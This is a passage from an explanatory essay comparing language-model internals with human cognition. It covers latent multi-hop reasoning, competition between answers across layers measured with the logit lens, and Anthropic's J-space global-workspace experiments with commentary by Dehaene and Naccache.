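The order is not inverted in the two-hop questions, which agrees with Biran and colleagues. In Llama's four-hop questions, the final answer appears before the first intermediate answer, even after filtering. At the last token alone, the order is completely reversed, with the three intermediate answers appearing at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1 on average and the final answer at 4.2. The results for GPT-J are less clear. In its four-hop questions, the final answer appears after all the intermediate ones on average, but that average is from only 42 questions.

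Liu and colleagues suggest that the words of the question can trigger the final answer at the last token without the network first completing the chain. They compare this to intuition. Whether the finding undermines the sequential account depends on what "decodable" means.

Patchscopes reads a vector by passing it through more layers in a second run, and those layers can do some of the computation. A vector that encodes only "the performer of Imagine" might lead the model to write "John Lennon" because the model identifies him during the second run. An early reading therefore shows that the vector contains enough for the model to produce the name, but the network may not have produced it by that layer. This also makes Biran and colleagues' early layer numbers weaker evidence of when each step is computed.

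Guessing is another possible explanation. If a question ends by asking for a country's official language, "English" is a reasonable guess even before the model has identified the country. Because the measure records the earliest layer at which the answer appears, a few lucky guesses in the lowest layers can reduce the average. Liu and colleagues removed noisy outputs from the readings, but that doesn't exclude good guesses, and neither does requiring the model to answer correctly.

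Their interventions help to separate information that can be decoded from the activations from information the model uses, because they measure how much the probability of the correct answer depends on each activation. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting the subject, and the damage increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, it did much less damage than corrupting the subject. Llama therefore shows the clearest inversion but seems to depend least on those early states. The early answer may have little effect on Llama's output, whereas GPT-J probably uses such associations when it answers.

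The inversion results and the swap results are compatible, because the swaps used two-hop questions and much larger models. No one seems to have looked for layer-order inversion in larger models on three- and four-hop questions.

### Correct answers without a middle step

Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could correctly guess the United States because she is American, without working out that the year was 1984. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove such questions. They kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, and they discarded questions that a model could still answer with the subject deleted. Their dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions.

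The study scored 41 models on questions where the model could recall each of the two facts separately but had to answer without writing down the intermediate step. These results come from the two best models.

| Model | All questions | Intermediate answer is a country | Intermediate answer is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The low overall figures mostly reflect questions whose intermediate answer is a year, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions. Only 166 have a country as the intermediate answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because facts about countries appear together more often in training data. In Mistral 7B, a small model, Patchscopes also detected the intermediate answer more often when it was a country, which suggests that the first step itself often fails with years.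 GPT-4o answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly when it was free to write out its steps. These models are from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models would do.

On a comparable dataset without the safeguards, models scored about three times as high. The researchers also checked Compositional Celebrities, the dataset that Shalev and colleagues used for their regressions. In 85% of its questions, the celebrity and the answer appear together in at least one document of one public collection of training text. This is true of every question about a capital and 88% of those about a currency. The overlap doesn't show that the models used a shortcut, but they could have used one on most of the questions behind those regressions.

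The training text of OLMo 7B, a small model, is completely open, so Yang and colleagues could rule out any training sequence that contained both subject and answer. For 110 questions, the model could recall both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the two facts first. So even a small model can combine facts that never appeared together in its training text, though this one rarely did.

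Ruling out shared documents doesn't prove that a network works through the steps in order. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) show in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* that a single-layer network can answer two-hop questions it never saw in training. Each input token adds a fixed set of scores to the possible outputs, and the network picks the output with the highest total. With invented numbers, the scores for the Dallas question would look like this:

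| Input | Texas | California | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "state containing" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "capital" | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | 7 | 5 |

The relation words select the type of answer, and "Dallas" raises the score of the right answer within each type. Without "capital", the same scores give Texas. Dallas was never paired with Austin in training, but the network learned the link because "Dallas" shares structure with "Texas", and "Texas" shares structure with "Austin". The steps were combined entirely during training, and the network does not compute them in sequence when it answers.

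Lin and colleagues also report that in fine-tuned mainstream language models, correct two-hop answers coincide with a direct link of this kind between subject and answer. A direct link can't fully explain cases where swapping the intermediate answer changes the final one accordingly, but it could account for some of the prompts where the swap fails, and for the shortcut in the Dallas graph.

### Two calculations side by side

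Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for a rough estimate of the sum and one for its last digit. On the first path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

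Each path computes its steps in order, but the two paths run in parallel. In the method taught at school, the ones have to be added before the tens, because adding 6 and 9 produces a 1 to carry. The network gets the right tens digit without carrying.

When a calculation has several steps, the network also has to avoid giving an intermediate result as the answer. For "(4 + 5) * 3", features for the sum push the model towards "9" by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication is still to come, the 9 also feeds into the next step, which gives 27. The push towards "9" remains, and the later steps have to outweigh it. Since a premature answer is a normal part of this process, the early answers that Liu and colleagues found are less surprising.

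### How people chain two operations

Sackur and Dehaene's task, in which people add 2 to a number or subtract 2 from it and then compare the result with 5, also provides evidence about order. For 4 plus 2, the result is 6, so the correct answer is "larger". A person who starts the comparison too soon will compare the 4 on the screen with 5 and lean towards "smaller". For 8 minus 2, both 8 and 6 are larger than 5, so starting early does no harm. Sackur and Dehaene analysed response times, and in another experiment made people respond on cue, which can force them to answer before they have finished.

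One study found that when people had to add or subtract and then compare the result, they carried out the two operations in roughly the right order, but not strictly one after the other. The comparison seemed to begin before the addition or subtraction was complete, and at first it used the digit on the screen instead of the result. The steps of human reasoning can therefore overlap, even when the second step needs the result of the first.

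Theories of the mind often separate the steps more sharply. In the simulated brain of *The Brain's Router*, sensory processing for two tasks runs in parallel, a memory buffer holds the results, and a central stage then processes them one at a time. *The focus of attention in working memory* models a task where people see two colours, recall the digit that goes with each, and add or subtract the digits. The model assumes that recall is one step and calculation the next, which Sackur and Dehaene's result suggests may be too simple.

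In both the human and network findings, the steps mostly follow the required order, but a process that should come later starts early on whatever information is already available. For people this is the digit on the screen, and for a network it may be the wording of the question. The resemblance is at the algorithmic level, but it is loose, because nobody seems to have given a model Sackur and Dehaene's task and checked whether "smaller" becomes active before "larger" for 4 plus two.

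A late result also affects people and networks differently. Someone who is slow to add two can still make the comparison and answer later. A network that identifies John Lennon in too late a layer has already passed the layers that could have supplied his wife's name, and it can't return to them within the same forward pass.

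## How one answer wins over its rivals

Someone who knows that Springfield is the capital of Illinois may still think of Chicago first, because it is the state's best-known city, and must then reject it to answer correctly. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing*, looked for the same competition between answers inside a forward pass. They also tested whether the way it develops across layers predicts how people handle the same questions. Most of these questions have only one hop, so the competing answers are final answers, not intermediate ones.

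The first version of the study covered three Llama-2 models and two image classifiers. The revision, which became the conference paper *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, covers 20 open models, of which 18 are language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters and two are image classifiers. The table shows the six domains.

| Domain | Example of a tempting wrong answer | Human data |
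|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | Chicago for Illinois | 56 people typed their answers |
| Recognising capitals | The same, with both cities on offer | 41 people pressed a key |
| Classifying animals | "Fish" for a whale | 108 people moved a mouse to a category |
| Gender bias | "Man" for somebody's grandmother who has a stereotypically male job | None |
| Syllogisms | "Valid" for a bad argument with a believable conclusion | Accuracy and response times from an earlier study |
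| Recognising objects | None in particular, since the images are distorted | Accuracy and response times for 17 sets of images |

A model might favor a wrong answer in its early layers for reasons other than how tempting that answer is. The researchers therefore compared items that have a tempting wrong answer with items that don't. Salmon is an example of the second kind, because it is a typical fish and "mammal" is hardly tempting.

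### Measuring a change of mind

At each layer, Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to read off the log probabilities of the correct answer and its rival, and subtracted one from the other:

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{Springfield}) - \log p_\ell(\text{Chicago})$$

The gap $\Delta_\ell$ is positive when Springfield is ahead at layer $\ell$ and negative when Chicago is. Here is an invented network with five layers.

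| Layer | Springfield | Chicago | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | −8 | −5 | −3 |
| 3 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | 4 |

"Change of mind" measures how large the reversal is. At layer 2, Chicago leads by 3, which makes it about 20 times as probable as Springfield. By layer 5, Springfield leads by 4, so the preference has swung by 7. "Time to decision" is the earliest layer from which the preference no longer changes sides, which is layer 4 here. If the gaps had been 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5, there would have been no change of mind, and the decision would have come at layer 2.

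On items with a tempting wrong answer, the models often favoured that answer in the middle layers before switching to the correct one. Mid-sized models were the most likely to do this. This may be because small models seldom reach the correct answer and large ones don't usually favour the wrong one for long. For the gender-bias items and the syllogisms, one of the two measures didn't show the expected difference.

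The syllogisms were a poor test of how the right answer wins in any case, because the models seldom reached it. In the first version of the study, all three Llama-2 models performed at around chance on them, and people did only slightly better. Llama-2 7B slightly favored the correct answer when logic and belief agreed, and the wrong one when they conflicted.

An answer can take the lead because later layers strengthen it or because they weaken its rival. To distinguish these, Hu and colleagues applied the logit lens to what each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose that a layer adds 3 to Springfield's logit and 1 to Chicago's. The difference between the two contributions is 3 − 1 = 2, and the difference between their sizes, ignoring signs, is also 2. Now suppose that the layer leaves Springfield alone and takes 2 from Chicago. The first difference is still 2, but the second is 0 −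 2 = −2. The researchers multiplied the pair of differences by a direction that represents strengthening:

$$\frac{2 + 2}{\sqrt{2}} = 2.83, \qquad \frac{2 + (-2)}{\sqrt{2}} = 0$$

The first layer gets a high score for strengthening the correct answer, and the second gets none. Hu and colleagues report observing no layers of the second kind, so the correct answer seems to win by gaining strength faster than its rival. The late layers that Yan and Jia studied did suppress answers, but only ones the model had already given.

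### What the layers add to predictions about people

People differ in how they respond to these items, and a model's final layer already predicts some of the difference. Hu and colleagues therefore built a baseline regression from four final-layer measures: the entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over different words), the rank of the correct answer, its log probability, and its lead over the wrong answer. They then added one layer-by-layer measure at a time and compared the regressions using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 3 means that the data are three times as probable under the larger regression as under the baseline.

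Many of the added measures improved predictions of people's accuracy and of signs of effort, such as response times, backspace presses, and how far the mouse strayed from a straight path to the chosen category. The improvement remained when the baseline came from the middle layer instead of the last one. However, many combinations of model, measure and behaviour had an $R^2$ close to zero, and the gains vary too much for a single figure to describe them.

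The first version's results were uneven. For syllogisms, the log probability of the correct answer, summed over all the layers of Llama-2 7B, improved predictions of human accuracy, and also of response times when logic and belief conflicted. In Llama-2 13B, none of the measures helped. In Llama-2 70B, several improved predictions of response times but not of accuracy. The larger of the two image classifiers did better. Its entropy, summed over the layers, significantly improved predictions of accuracy in 94% of tests and of response time in 71%.

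Larger models were not consistently better at predicting human behaviour either. In the revision, they explained more of its variation for syllogisms and for recognising capitals, but less for classifying animals.

### Override, or competing intuitions

Syllogisms are the classic setting for this kind of conflict in people. One example is "All birds lay eggs. Sparrows lay eggs. So sparrows are birds." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since crocodiles also lay eggs and aren't birds. People tend to accept such arguments anyway because they judge an argument more favourably when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Hu and colleagues took their syllogisms from an earlier study by Lampinen and colleagues, which found the same bias in language models.

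In the classical dual-process account, belief supplies the default answer, "valid", and the correct answer cannot compete until slower Type 2 reasoning produces it.

The psychologist Wim De Neys has proposed instead that both answers can begin as intuitions. One comes from the believability of the conclusion, and the other from simple logical principles that the person has practised until they are automatic. The two arise together but may differ in strength. If the belief-based intuition has a strength of 9 and the logical one has a strength of 2, the person will probably say "valid" without hesitating. If the strengths are 6 and 5, the person notices a conflict, which triggers deliberation.

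The main evidence for this proposal is that people who get such problems wrong tend to be slower and less confident than they are on problems where belief and logic agree. That would be surprising if only the believable answer had occurred to them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a superficial feature of the wording that usually goes with bad arguments could also make people hesitate.

The layer readings resemble De Neys's competing intuitions more than the classical account. Both answers have a score at every layer, and the gap between them changes as the layers add to each. The tempting answer leads and the correct one then replaces it, as in the classical account, but the readings show no point at which a second, slower process starts. A forward pass also cannot use extra layers when its candidates conflict, so it lacks the deliberation that conflict is supposed to trigger in De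 Neys's account.

This is a modest resemblance. The logit lens gives every word in the vocabulary a probability at every layer, so finding two answers side by side is weak evidence by itself. The reversals matter because they go with the items on which people would feel a conflict. Moreover, when Hu and colleagues predicted response times and other signs of effort, they usually included only trials that people had answered correctly, whereas conflict detection concerns the trials that people get wrong. A closer test would take syllogisms that a model gets wrong and compare its middle layers on believable and neutral conclusions. If the correct answer comes close to winning only when belief and logic conflict, the model has something like the hesitation that De Neys describes.

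### Whether layers can stand for time

"Time to decision" is measured in layers and human response time in milliseconds, so comparing them assumes that a network's depth can stand in for the time a person takes. This assumption fails in one respect, because the number of layers is fixed. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, every token's residual stream gets 64 updates, which *transformer dynamics* calls pseudo-time steps. The length of a written chain of thought varies with the question, so it may be a more natural counterpart of response time. Still, the order of the layers could correspond to early and late stages of human processing.

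Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues tested this with reading in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025). People spend longer on words that are hard to predict. Surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given the words before it, measures this difficulty. The researchers calculated surprisal from each layer of 21 models, then measured how much better they could predict human responses by adding it to word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two preceding words.

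They compared two fast responses with two slow ones. The fast responses were how long the eyes first rest on a word (about 200 milliseconds) and how long people take to press a key for the next word. The slow responses were the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and a response from the Maze task, where people build a sentence by repeatedly choosing the more plausible of two words.

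The table shows how well surprisal from each fifth of the layers predicted some of these responses. Higher numbers mean better predictions, but only numbers in the same row are comparable. The readings come from the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that adds a translation step trained separately for each layer.

| Text and response | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
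| Stories, key presses | 16.88 | 14.53 | 11.36 | 8.14 | 6.32 |
| Stories, Maze | 9.70 | 17.56 | 24.15 | 32.86 | 39.63 |
| ZuCo sentences, first gaze | 30.48 | 27.16 | 22.56 | 17.29 | 8.77 |
| ZuCo sentences, N400 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Filler sentences, first gaze | 8.94 | 10.91 | 12.91 | 13.81 | 14.00 |
| Filler sentences, Maze | 9.96 | 28.27 | 52.00 | 73.38 | 88.64 |

The first four rows fit the idea that early layers correspond to fast responses. The two ZuCo rows are especially useful because the gaze and brain data came from the same people at the same time. The fifth row, which covers filler sentences from a separate experiment, doesn't fit, because first gaze is a fast response but matches the last layers best. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that the sentences' complexity may explain this.

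They also offer an explanation based on context rather than time. Early layers use little context. Their surprisal closely resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, and the resemblance fades steadily with depth. In ordinary reading, people may use context sparingly because working memory is limited, whereas the Maze task forces them to use it. Depth would then reflect how much context goes into a prediction, and slow responses would match deep layers only because both tend to involve more context.

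Later results favour this explanation. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), a follow-up by Kuribayashi and colleagues found that shallow layers better match natural reading, while deep layers better match the difficulty of syntactically demanding sentences. If depth simply stood for time, the kind of sentence shouldn't matter so much. The researchers in the 2025 study also couldn't confirm the link between fast responses and early layers when they added second-pass gaze and the P600, another brain response.

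The early layers' dependence on simple word statistics might also explain the Illinois example. Chicago appears in text far more often than Springfield does as the name of a capital. A middle layer might favour Chicago because it hasn't yet made full use of the word "capital", without having anything like an intuition. The comparison items can't fully rule this out, because a tempting answer is generally a more common word or one more closely associated with the question.

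### Words that settle late

Kuribayashi and colleagues looked for the layers that best fit a whole set of responses. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, asked whether a person spends longer on a particular word when a model settles its prediction of that word in later layers, which is closer to Hu and colleagues' question. They measured how late the prediction settles by resolution depth, which averages the depths at which the word's surprisal changes, giving more weight to larger changes.

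As an example, take a network with four steps, whose midpoints lie at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 of its depth. One word's surprisal changes by 6, 1, 1 and 0 at these steps, and another's by 0, 1, 1 and 6. Their resolution depths are

$$\frac{6(0.125) + 0.375 + 0.625}{8} = 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.375 + 0.625 + 6(0.875)}{8} = 0.78$$

If both words start and end with the same surprisal, the final layer can't tell them apart, but the second settles much later.

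Riccio and Maturo used ten models to calculate resolution depth for 81,957 words from eight collections of reading data. People read words that settled late more slowly than equally surprising words that settled early. The effect was tiny, since adding resolution depth raised the likelihood of each held-out reading time by about 0.026% on average, roughly a third of what entropy contributes. The gain also varied between collections, and when the researchers treated the eight as a sample of all possible collections, the average gain was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.37).

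Mamba, a language model with a different design from the transformer, adjusts a "timestep" at each word, which governs how its memory changes. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) found in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* that this timestep predicts reading times, even after controlling for surprisal from GPT-2. So a correlation between layer depth and human response times isn't enough to show that layers are the right counterpart of time.

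### Difficulty that people and models share

People and models could take longer over the same items without processing them in a similar way. Almost everyone finds the capital of Burkina Faso harder to recall than the capital of France, because it comes up less often in conversation and in text. A model may settle on "Ouagadougou" at a late layer for the same reason that people are slow to recall it. The two measures would then be correlated because both depend on how often a fact comes up.

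Hu and colleagues conclude only that similar properties of an item may help or hinder both people and models, and in the first version of the paper they say that their measures predict human behaviour but don't yet explain it. Their baseline partly controls for difficulty, because an item that is hard for a model should usually leave it less confident at the final layer, and the regressions already take this confidence into account. But confidence is an imperfect measure of difficulty. If it misses some of the difficulty, almost any other measure that reflects difficulty will improve the prediction, including the number of layers before the model settles.

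*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) took the same approach to vision. The researchers showed more than 300 people two views of one object and a picture of another, and asked them to find the odd one out. For a network that performed about as well as people, they identified the earliest layer at which it picked the right picture and kept that answer through the later layers. This measure is very close to time to decision. People took longer when that layer was later, even after the researchers controlled for the network's confidence, with a partial correlation of about 0.16. The layer therefore accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in response times that confidence leaves unexplained, and leftover differences in difficulty could explain an effect that small.

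Riccio and Maturo have a better reply, at least for reading. They shuffled the order of the layers below the output before calculating resolution depth. This keeps each layer's surprisal, and with it the information about how hard the word is, but removes the order in which the prediction develops. Resolution depth calculated from the original order predicted reading times better than the shuffled version in seven of the eight collections, and untrained networks gave no gain. The order of the layers therefore seems to carry some information about reading that a general measure of difficulty would miss. Nobody seems to have run this test on questions like the one about Illinois.

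Varying how long people have to think would be a more decisive test, because the items and their difficulty would stay the same. If the middle layers correspond to an early stage of human thought, people who have to answer within a second should say "Chicago" more often. Across states, their errors should also match the middle layers' preferences more closely than the final layer's. Hu and colleagues suggest an experiment of this kind, and cite computer vision work in which changing a network's architecture made it more similar to people under time pressure.

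## Limited capacity and the comparison with a global workspace

If Chicago and Springfield compete, it should be for something that only one of them can have, which in global workspace theory is a place in the workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe how experiments on people detect this competition. The two neuroscientists developed the neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, and Anthropic invited them to comment on its claim that the J-space works like such a workspace.

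The best-known sign of a global workspace in the brain is ignition. A picture too faint to notice sets off activity that stays within specialised circuits and quickly dies away. If the picture is strong enough to notice, the activity suddenly amplifies itself after about 250 milliseconds, spreads to many regions and persists. At the threshold of noticing, the same picture can produce the full response on one trial and almost none on the next, with little in between. If the response simply grew with the strength of the picture, a picture at the threshold would produce an intermediate response.

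The workspace also handles only one piece of content at a time, so when two tasks overlap, the response to the second can be hundreds of milliseconds late. People can typically hold only three or four items in working memory. On this theory, an intermediate answer in the workspace keeps competing answers out.

### A small component with a large effect

In the two-hop experiments described earlier, swapping the J-space component of an intermediate answer redirected the final answer far more often than swapping the rest of its representation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the same contrast for a simpler task, in which Sonnet 4.5 thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. The researchers represented each item by the average hidden state that followed a request like "Tell me about rugby", minus the average for 100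 other concepts. They replaced the model's chosen item with another, using either the whole J-lens vector or one part of this representation.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming task: new item reached the top five | Two-hop questions: matching answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

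In the naming task, the J-space component carried 6% to 7% of the variance of the representation. Variance is proportional to squared length, so a component with 7% of the variance is about √0.07 = 0.26 times as long as the whole vector, and the remainder is 0.96 times as long. The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference between 59% and 5%. The last row suggests that the remainder has an effect because later layers can derive the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space. Holding the J-space fixed prevents this.

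Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network also amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space content to later tokens. When the researchers inserted a concept into the user's message and asked the model what it noticed, it named the concept 54% of the time. Disabling the top 1% of these heads reduced this rate to 9% but hardly changed the model's predictions for ordinary text. Disabling random heads did not reduce the rate.

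Part of this result follows from the method. The J-lens selects directions for their large average effect on the model's output, so we would expect swaps along them to affect the output more than swaps of equal size along other directions. The comparison with a workspace therefore requires that the J-space matter for some uses of a concept and not for others, which the method doesn't guarantee.

### Using a fact without the J-space

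The Spanish passages described earlier are such a case. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the language but not the language it wrote in. The model could also still detect a French sentence inserted into the passage.

Information about line length isn't always in the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with fixed-width lines, it breaks them in about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. But no numbers appear in the J-lens while it does this, and the swap of the forties for the sixties changed its answers about line length without moving the break. The model seems to bring the count into the J-space only when it has to report it or do something further with it.

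In a third experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. They then removed the direction for the implied country, France, from the early layers of the range where the J-space is active. The model could still name France when asked to, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often as before. Removing the direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The model apparently needs the early representation to reject the answer, much as a person must reject Chicago when asked for the capital of Illinois.

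In the broadest test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They spared any word already among the ten likeliest next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. With the widest removal, Sonnet 4.5 went from near-perfect performance on two-hop questions to almost zero. Its performance on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and TriviaQA's factual questions fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance barely changed on multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, judging sentiment or grammar, and extracting an answer from a passage.

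Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. Another possible division is that the tasks the model could still do well let it choose an option, label a text or copy a phrase, while those it did worse on mostly require it to produce something of its own. Arithmetic word problems count against this alternative, because the removal harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though writing out the working produces more text.

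It is also unclear what makes a task automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an automatic task for a language model could be defined as one that doesn't need the J-space. The finding that the model can still do automatic tasks without the J-space would then be true by definition. Their examples don't clearly separate automatic tasks from other tasks either. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things the model does without its J-space, but the model did worse on TriviaQA without it.

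Sackur and Dehaene's participants could do either of two operations on a digit they hadn't consciously seen, but could not chain them. A model without its J-space also fails to chain two facts, but the parallel with people holds only if it can still recall each fact separately. Its reduced performance on TriviaQA makes that uncertain. To find out, researchers could ask the same model which animal spins webs and, separately, how many legs a spider has.

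### Halfway between two countries

To look for ignition, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. A network turns each input token into a vector, its embedding, before the first layer. For a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers mixed the embeddings of two countries, for instance Spain and France:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{Spain}} + \alpha\,e_{\text{France}}$$

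They increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and measured where the hidden state $h_\ell$ at each layer lay between its values for the two pure inputs:

$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}$$

The share $s_\ell$ is 0 for pure Spain, 1 for pure France and 0.5 for a state halfway along the line between them. It doesn't depend on the J-lens. If a layer just passed on the mixture, the share would rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a change of 0.8 in $\alpha$.

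With 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the early layers behaved roughly like this. The transition then became much sharper between layers 21 and 42, on a scale where the network's layers run from 0 to 100. From about layer 38, where the J-space starts to carry meaningful content, the state was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some value of $\alpha$. For the most ambiguous mixtures, the J-space component had mostly settled by halfway through the network. The rest of the state often had not settled by then, but did so a little later.

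Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that ignition remained to be demonstrated. This analysis came afterwards, and they accept that it shows a quick change to an all-or-none representation. But it differs from the human experiments, in which a person can respond differently to the same picture on two trials. The network's two groups of responses come from different sentences and pairs of countries. The sharpening also begins before the J-space carries much, and it occurs outside the J-space too. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of other networks, so a network may simply tend to treat an unfamiliar input as the nearest familiar one.

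The mixture also tests only part of ignition, because it varies which country the model receives while keeping the total input at full strength. Ignition in people is partly about whether a weak signal enters the workspace at all. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model that accepts images the same picture at different levels of contrast. If the J-space works like the human workspace, the picture's name should appear in it suddenly at some contrast, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily with contrast.

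### Counting words and counting ideas

The J-space seems large compared with human working memory, which holds three or four items. To estimate its capacity, the researchers rebuilt each hidden state from a growing number of J-lens vectors and stopped when the next vector improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically took about 25 vectors, which together explained less than 10% of the hidden state's variance.

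But 25 active words may represent fewer than 25 ideas, because related words become active together. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers tested this with lists of 80 words, counting a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the J-space's range. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few. When they were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were present at any time, and only one or two at a single layer. When a list moved from animals to colours, the animals were no longer present after a few words.

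Dehaene and Naccache suspected that the figure of 25 was too high, and suggested that the J-space might hold a single context or state of mind instead of dozens of separate contents. The list results mostly support them. However, the model's figure of six is closer to the human figure of four than one would expect, since the two measure different things. The human limit is on what people can remember once the items are gone. A word that drops out of the model's J-space is still in the text, and attention can go back to it at any later token. The J-space is therefore more like what a person is thinking about at the moment than like everything they could recall.

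A bottleneck should also make two tasks interfere with each other. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on two subjects, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or on one subject and a calculation, such as 3² − 2. They then measured how often both appeared in the J-lens at the same token. For comparison, they used prompts that gave each instruction on its own to estimate how much overlap to expect if the two tasks did not affect each other.

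| What the model had to keep in mind | Chance that the second also appears | Expected if the tasks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two subjects | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A subject and a sum | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two subjects can share a token almost freely, but a calculation largely excludes the other subject from its token. In one example, "citrus" words appeared at one token of the copied text and the answer, seven, at another. The answer also appeared less often when the model had a subject to think about as well. It reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 72% of those trials, compared with 95% when the calculation was the only task.

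This is probably the closest the model comes to the human bottleneck. A person delays the second task by a fraction of a second. A forward pass can't pause, but the model can do one task at one token and the other at the next. The measure is whether a word appears in the J-lens, not how quickly or accurately the model answers, so it can't be compared directly with a human delay. Dehaene and Naccache see these results as signs of limited capacity, but leave open whether the limits resemble human ones.

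### Loops, neurons and further tests

Dehaene and Naccache accept most of the functional comparison with a global workspace. The contents of the J-space are reportable, few, widely connected to the rest of the network and available for many operations, and they play a larger role in deliberate reasoning than in routine prediction. Their main reservations are about mechanism. The first is that the model lacks loops like those that keep a thought active in the brain after its cause has disappeared. They acknowledge that successive layers can play a similar role, as in step-by-step arithmetic, and that the model's written output feeds back into it.

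They also expect the human workspace to depend on particular neurons with long connections, concentrated in certain regions, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. This difference is only physical. The network's lack of loops matters more to the comparison of procedures, because loops let a person hold an intermediate answer for as long as the second step takes.

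Several of the experiments they propose are standard tests from human research. One, which they call the local-global test, uses sequences like AAAAB. Someone who has heard this sequence repeatedly should expect the B, even though an A is usually followed by another A. People can unconsciously learn which sound tends to follow which, but need consciousness to learn the pattern of the whole sequence. A model without its J-space should therefore still predict the next item from the last one, but fail when the pattern of the whole sequence leads to a different prediction.

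People can unconsciously learn that one event accompanies another, but apparently not if a second or two separates them. Jack Lindsey, who led the Anthropic team, adapted this for a language model by making the first word of a sequence determine the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that removing the J-space impairs the prediction when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent. This is a little surprising, since attention can reach "violin" across any gap. The distance itself may matter, or the model may treat adjacent words as a familiar phrase.

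Dehaene and Naccache's commentary isn't an independent check. They discussed drafts with Lindsey, the team ran some of its experiments in response, and they have an interest in the outcome because the theory is theirs. Anthropic published the commentary with two other invited pieces in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI. The other, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model, which matters because outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights. The flag experiments in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* extend the swaps to models that process images, but don't test for ignition or a bottleneck.

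Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in a global workspace, while Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

### Whether a second candidate can still reach the next step

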